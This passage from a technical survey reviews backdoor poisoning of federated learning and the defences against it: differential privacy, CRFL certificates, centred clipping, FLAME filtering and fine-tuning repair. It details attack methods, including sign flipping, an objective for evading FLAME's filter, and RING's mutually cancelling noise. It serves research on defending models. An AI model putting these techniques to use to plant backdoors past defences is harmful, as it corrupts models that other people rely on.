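Random noise probably weakens a backdoor indirectly, by disturbing all the model's parameters at once. Honest clients then repair the model's ordinary behaviour, but only the attacker repairs the backdoor. In the earlier formula for a backdoor that honest training partly undoes, this would raise $u$, the share lost in each round. The noise is too small to offset the attacker's push directly. With a bound of 5 and 30 clients, an attacker who always pushes in the same direction can move the model by 4.2 over 25 rounds. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 would typically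 move it by only 0.125 along that direction in the same time, because random steps mostly cancel.

### Enough noise for privacy

Full differential privacy limits how much any one client can change the outcome of training. For any set of outcomes $A$, it guarantees

$$P[A \text{ with the client}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A \text{ without the client}] + \delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Weak differential privacy does not provide a useful guarantee of this kind because it ignores the noise it added in earlier rounds. Privacy losses accumulate, so a budget of $\varepsilon$ per round can grow to $r\varepsilon$ after $r$ rounds. The full version keeps track of the total and stops training once it has used up the budget.

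The inequality also limits backdoors, since a working backdoor is one possible outcome of training. Suppose the model would have a 0.1% chance of acquiring the backdoor without the attacker. If $\varepsilon = 3$ and $\delta$ is negligible, one malicious client can raise that chance to at most 2%. Each additional colluding client adds another 3 to $\varepsilon$, so the limit rises to 40% for two clients and exceeds 100% for three, which means it no longer restricts them. The guarantee therefore covers very few attackers, though the noise may work better in practice than the guarantee implies.

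*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) compares two ways of adding the noise. In central differential privacy, the server clips the updates and adds noise to their average. In local differential privacy, each client clips its gradients and adds noise during its own training, so it doesn't have to trust the server. One single-attacker experiment used EMNIST digits and 2,400 clients, 1% of whom took part in each round.

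| Defence | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| Norm clipping | 37 |
| Weak differential privacy | 16 |
| Local differential privacy | 10 |
| Central differential privacy | 6 |

Naseri and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy in this experiment as limited, but the loss can be much larger when few clients take part. Central differential privacy adds noise to each parameter of the average with a standard deviation of $zC/n$, where $z$ is a multiplier that depends on the privacy budget. With $C = 3$, $z = 1$ and 30 clients, the standard deviation is 0.1. In a network with 44,426 parameters, like Lycklama and colleagues' digit network, the noise vector would have a length of about 21, while the average of the clipped updates cannot be longer than 3. With 3,000 clients, the noise vector would have a length of about 0.2.

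In another experiment by Naseri and colleagues, ten clients trained a model to classify faces by gender under central differential privacy. At a privacy budget of 4.7, the model's accuracy was 57%, not much better than guessing. It reached 83% only at a looser budget of 8.1.

Local noise has a different weakness, because a malicious client can leave it out. Naseri and colleagues found that when only honest clients add noise, the backdoor can become more successful than without any defence.

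### What a certificate covers

Most of the evidence for these defences comes from testing them against known attacks. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, instead prove that certain backdoors cannot change certain predictions. CRFL stands for certifiably robust federated learning. It uses both clipping and noise, but it clips the global model rather than the clients' updates:

1. The server averages the updates as usual and adds them to the model.
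2. If the norm of the whole model exceeds a limit, the server scales the model down to that limit.
3. It adds Gaussian noise to every parameter and sends the noisy model to the clients for the next round.
4. After the last round, it makes many noisy copies of the clipped model, 1,000 in the experiments. The copies vote on each test input.

The certificate applies to one test input at a time. It guarantees that the vote would have been the same if the attackers had trained on clean data, as long as their changes to each training example were smaller than a radius $r$. It does not guarantee that the answer is correct. For one malicious client, the radius is

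$$r = \frac{\sigma}{p\,b\,\tau\,\lambda\,q\,L}\,\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\!\big(1-(\sqrt{v_1}-\sqrt{v_2})^2\big)}{2K}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the attacked round, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are cautious estimates of the vote shares of the two leading answers. In the first denominator, $p$ is the attacker's weight in the average, $b$ its boost factor, $\tau$ its number of training steps, $\lambda$ its learning rate and $q$ the poisoned share of each batch. $L$ measures how strongly the gradient depends on the data, and $K$ reflects how much of the attack's effect survives the later rounds.

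Doubling the boost factor $b$ halves CRFL's certified radius. If the attacker boosts its update enough for model replacement at a server rate of 1, the product $pb$ equals 1, and adding more honest clients no longer helps. CRFL does not limit $b$, because it does not clip individual updates. The server cannot observe the boost or the poisoned share, so the certificate holds only if the server has not underestimated them.

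The factor $K$ is a product with one term for each clean round after the attack,

$$2\Phi(R/\sigma) - 1$$

where $R$ is the limit on the model's norm and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In theory, enough clean rounds make the radius as large as one likes. If $R$ is twice $\sigma$, each term is about 0.954, and 50 rounds increase the radius by a factor of 3.2. But a logistic regression on 28-by-28-pixel digits has 7,850 parameters, so the noise vector would be about 44 times as long as the longest permitted model. If $R$ is five times $\sigma$, each term differs from 1 by less than a millionth and extra rounds hardly help. Xie and colleagues indeed found that more rounds did not increase the largest radius they could certify.

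The proof also assumes that the loss function is convex and that all the attackers strike once, in the same round, and then train honestly. The experiments used logistic regression, which has a convex loss, but the losses of neural networks aren't convex. More noise increased the certified radius and reduced accuracy.

Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, attacked CRFL outside these assumptions. They trained neural networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Their attack does not boost updates. A malicious client picks about 1% of the weights in each layer, the ones that matter least for ordinary inputs, and flips their signs where this makes the network respond more strongly to the trigger. The client also optimises the trigger and trains on ordinary and triggered images together.

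With noise of standard deviation 0.001, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time. Fang and Chen could stop it in most rounds by adding more noise, but the model then lost nearly half of the accuracy it had under plain averaging. On Tiny-ImageNet, training on triggered images alone gave 51% success after 50 rounds. Flipping the signs raised this to 71%, and optimising the trigger raised it to 99%. These results don't contradict the theorem, but they show that the certificate gives little information about the networks people would want to protect.

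### Clipping around a reference point

Ordinary clipping limits each update's distance from zero, although honest updates often share a common part that reflects what all the clients are learning. Suppose each honest update has norm 2, made up of a common part of length 1.6 and an individual part of length 1.2 at right angles to it. A server that knew the common part could subtract it and clip the remainder at 1.2, instead of clipping whole updates at 2, without shortening any honest update.

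Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses this idea. The server chooses a reference vector $v$, such as the previous round's aggregate, and computes

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac1n \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{d_k - v}{\max(1,\ \|d_k - v\|/C)}$$

The server then moves the model by $\eta v_{\text{new}}$. If $v = 0$, this is ordinary norm clipping. The method should help most when the clients' updates are similar and change little from one round to the next. Late in training, honest updates mostly cancel, so their common part is small and the method helps little. If the common part had length 0.2 in the example, the individual parts would still have length 1.99.

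Using the previous aggregate $v$ as the reference also lets the attacker work out where the server will centre the ball. Any client that received the last two global models can recover $v$ by subtracting one from the other and dividing by $\eta$. The attacker can then send $v$ plus a vector of length $C$ in any direction, and the server will not clip it. Ozfatura and colleagues have studied attacks that exploit centred clipping in this way.

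A malicious client that takes part in every round also shifts the reference itself. Let malicious clients make up a share $\alpha$ of each round and always add the same vector of length $C$ to $v$. If the honest updates keep the same mean and the server clips none of them, the aggregate settles at a distance of

$$\frac{\alpha C}{1-\alpha}$$

from that mean. With one malicious client in 30 and $C = 1.2$, the distance is 0.041, compared with a push of up to 0.067 under ordinary clipping at 2. The attacker would need about 60% more rounds to move the model equally far. Centring therefore slows a persistent attacker but does not stop it, because the model still moves in the attacker's direction in every round.

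Because the reference $v$ can be public, a client could prove that the norm of $d_k - v$ is within the bound in much the same way as it does for $d_k$ in RoFL. Centred clipping should therefore be compatible with secure aggregation.

### Filtering, then clipping

A server that can see individual updates can discard those that point in unusual directions instead of just shortening them. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combine this with clipping and noise, because noise alone would have to be strong enough to ruin the model's ordinary accuracy. By first removing the most harmful updates and limiting the rest, they hope to need much less noise. FLAME works as follows:

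1. The server computes the angle between every pair of client models and groups the models with HDBSCAN, a clustering method. It discards the outliers.
2. It clips the remaining updates to the median norm.
3. It averages them and adds Gaussian noise. A formula sets the amount, so the server doesn't need to experiment with poisoned data.

HDBSCAN determines the number of groups from the data. An attacker can exploit a fixed number. If the server always forms two groups and the attacker plants two very different backdoors, the models carrying one of them may be grouped with the honest models.

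Each of the three steps is meant to stop attacks that the others miss. An attacker can avoid the filter by making its update resemble the honest ones, but this usually weakens the backdoor, and the noise should then erase it. Boosting the weak update would help it survive the noise, but clipping removes the boost. Nguyen and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. They report that FLAME removed backdoors from image classifiers, word-prediction models and intrusion detectors for household devices with a negligible loss of accuracy.

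Fenaux and colleagues broke FLAME by training a malicious model against all three steps at once. The attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{class}} + \frac{c_1}{|H|}\sum_{k \in H}\big(1-\cos(w_1, w_k)\big) + c_2\,\max(0,\ \ell - \|d_1\|)^2$$

where $w_1$ is the attacker's model, $d_1$ its update and $H$ the group of models that the filter accepts. The first term covers ordinary and backdoor examples. The second rewards the attacker for pointing the same way as the accepted models. The third penalises updates shorter than $\ell$, since a short update would not use the full length that clipping allows and the noise could drown it out.

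On CIFAR-10, two malicious clients out of 20 reached a success rate of 55.61% against FLAME, and eight reached 98.25%. FLAME still did better than norm clipping, which a single malicious client defeated. FLAME was harder to defeat on handwritten digits, where the attack needed eight malicious clients. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a small network trained on a simple task leaves less room to hide a backdoor.

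Their attacker sees the honest updates in advance, which helps it more against the filter than against clipping, because to pass the filter it must know which direction the honest models move in. A real attacker could only estimate that direction, for instance by training on its own clean data, and might need more clients.

### Noise as cover for an attacker

Filters work less well when clients add privacy noise to their updates, because the noise makes malicious and honest updates look alike. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called RING that exploits this. Adding the prescribed noise makes a malicious client hard to detect but also weakens its attack. To stay hidden and keep a strong effect, the malicious clients in RING add noise that cancels when the server sums their updates.

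Each of the $m$ malicious clients in a round draws a random vector $z_j$, and client $j$ adds

$$\zeta_j = z_j - \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k$$

to its update. These vectors sum to zero, like the masks in secure aggregation, so with equal weights only the backdoor is left in the total. Seen individually, each vector looks like ordinary privacy noise with slightly less variance. With six malicious clients, the variance is five sixths of the normal amount.

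The main experiments had 120 clients, with 30 taking part in each round, six of them malicious. Across four datasets and six filtering defences, RING averaged a success rate of 90.3%. Malicious clients that added ordinary noise averaged 57.5%, and those that added none averaged 51.9%. The table shows the results for FLAME on handwritten digits, in per cent.

| Noise added by malicious clients | Success without a filter | Success against FLAME | Malicious updates kept | Honest updates kept |
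|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed noise | 96.56 | 69.25 | 37 | 59 |
| None | 99.95 | 11.36 | 2 | 70 |
| Cancelling noise (RING) | 99.98 | 99.99 | 92 | 44 |

Against RING, FLAME kept nearly all the malicious updates and threw away more than half of the honest ones, so its filter increased the proportion of malicious updates.

RING needs honest clients to add enough noise to mask the malicious updates, and enough malicious clients to spread its own noise across. In the same test, relaxing the privacy budget from 5 to 10 reduced the noise that honest clients added, and RING's success rate against FLAME fell to 11.19%. With only two malicious clients, their noise vectors are exact opposites, which some filters can detect. In that case, RING's success rate against FLAME was 83.10% on the digits but only 24.86% on the sentiment of tweets.

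Noise from clients also makes clipping less effective, because it lengthens honest updates. In a network of 44,426 parameters, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 adds a vector of length 2.1, about as long as a large honest update in Sun and colleagues' digit task. The server then has to raise its clipping bound to leave honest updates intact. If the server instead adds the noise after averaging, the noise doesn't lengthen individual updates, and malicious clients can't cancel it because they don't know it in advance. Li and colleagues also tried several countermeasures that keep the noise on the clients, and report that all of them reduced accuracy or privacy.

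### Repairing the model with clean data

A server can also try to remove a backdoor after malicious updates have got through. Fenaux and colleagues do this by fine-tuning the global model on a small set of clean examples, using a method adapted from ordinary machine learning that starts with a high learning rate. In federated learning the method often made the gradients explode, so they clipped the gradients during fine-tuning. This clipping is used only to stabilise the repair and does not limit the clients' updates.

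Fine-tuning alone fails as easily as norm clipping alone. One malicious client in 20 boosted its updates so much that the backdoor survived fine-tuning, with a success rate of 87.47%. Clipping prevents such boosting, which is the basis of Fenaux and colleagues' theory of how to combine defences.

Fenaux and colleagues rank attacks by the distance $\Delta$ between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Bounding and filtering stop attacks with $\Delta$ above a threshold $\Delta_1$, and fine-tuning removes those with $\Delta$ below another threshold $\Delta_2$, so an attack can succeed only if its $\Delta$ lies between $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_1$. For example, if filtering stops everything above 3 and fine-tuning removes everything below 2, an attack at 2.5 gets through. They conjecture that some pair of defences has $\Delta_2 \ge \Delta_1$, which would leave no gap.

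The argument fits filtering better than clipping, because a filter can remove a very large update, while clipping shortens it to the bound and still adds it to the average. For clipping, a better argument is that the bound limits $\Delta$ and the combination works if fine-tuning can remove everything below that limit.

Fenaux and colleagues tested the combinations on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knew the defence, its settings and all the honest updates. They count a defence as broken when the attack succeeds at least half the time. The last two columns give attack success and accuracy, in per cent, with fine-tuning. Both were measured with the number of malicious clients that broke the defence, or with eight if the defence was not broken.

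| Defence combined with fine-tuning | Clients needed without fine-tuning | Clients needed with fine-tuning | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.66 | 74.86 |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.87 | 76.03 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.51 | 79.56 |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.86 | 83.50 |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.73 | 79.11 |

Three combinations withstood attacks even when 40% of the clients were malicious, which no single defence in the study did. They also worked when the photographs were divided unevenly among the clients, and on handwritten digits. Fine-tuning raised the number of clients an attacker needed to defeat norm clipping from one to four, but did not change the number needed to defeat median-of-means.

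Some of these defences held only partly. With Multi-Metrics, the backdoor still worked on more than a third of the triggered images, while weaker attacks on the same combination succeeded only 3% to 4% of the time. The effect on accuracy also varied. With eight malicious clients, adding server fine-tuning lowered FLAME's accuracy from 80.06% to 74.86% but raised Multi-Metrics' accuracy by about one percentage point.

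The attacks in these tests are designed to beat the filter or the bound, with nothing added to help them survive fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues argue that nothing more is needed, because the best attack on the first defence has the largest $\Delta$ that gets through and so is also the hardest to repair. This follows only if the difficulty of repair depends on $\Delta$ alone. Two updates can be equally far from the honest average and still differ in how easily clean training erases them. Neurotoxin, for example, makes its backdoor harder to erase by avoiding the weights that honest clients change most. It failed against the three combinations, but an attacker could simulate the fine-tuning and train a backdoor to withstand it.

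Fine-tuning might also fail to remove backdoors that rely on rare inputs, such as the sevens in the Swedish church records. Clean examples drawn from ordinary data would contain few or none of these, just as honest clients' data does. An optimised trigger that partly works on an unattacked model would also keep some of its effect. Results from two image datasets and a particular set of attacks support the conjecture that a pair of defences can close the gap, but there is no proof.

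The server needs 2,000 clean examples for the repair, or 4% of the training data, which is slightly less than an average client holds. More data brought almost no benefit. A hospital that runs a federation could probably use its own records. A phone company may find this harder, because it often chooses federated learning to avoid collecting such data. Fenaux and colleagues suggest using public data or data from volunteers.

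Fine-tuning needs only the global model, so a server can use it with secure aggregation. The three combinations that withstood the attacks all compare individual updates, so an operator would have to run them on encrypted or divided updates, with the overhead described earlier for two-server systems. An operator who can't do this can still combine norm clipping with fine-tuning, but four malicious clients out of 20 defeated that combination.
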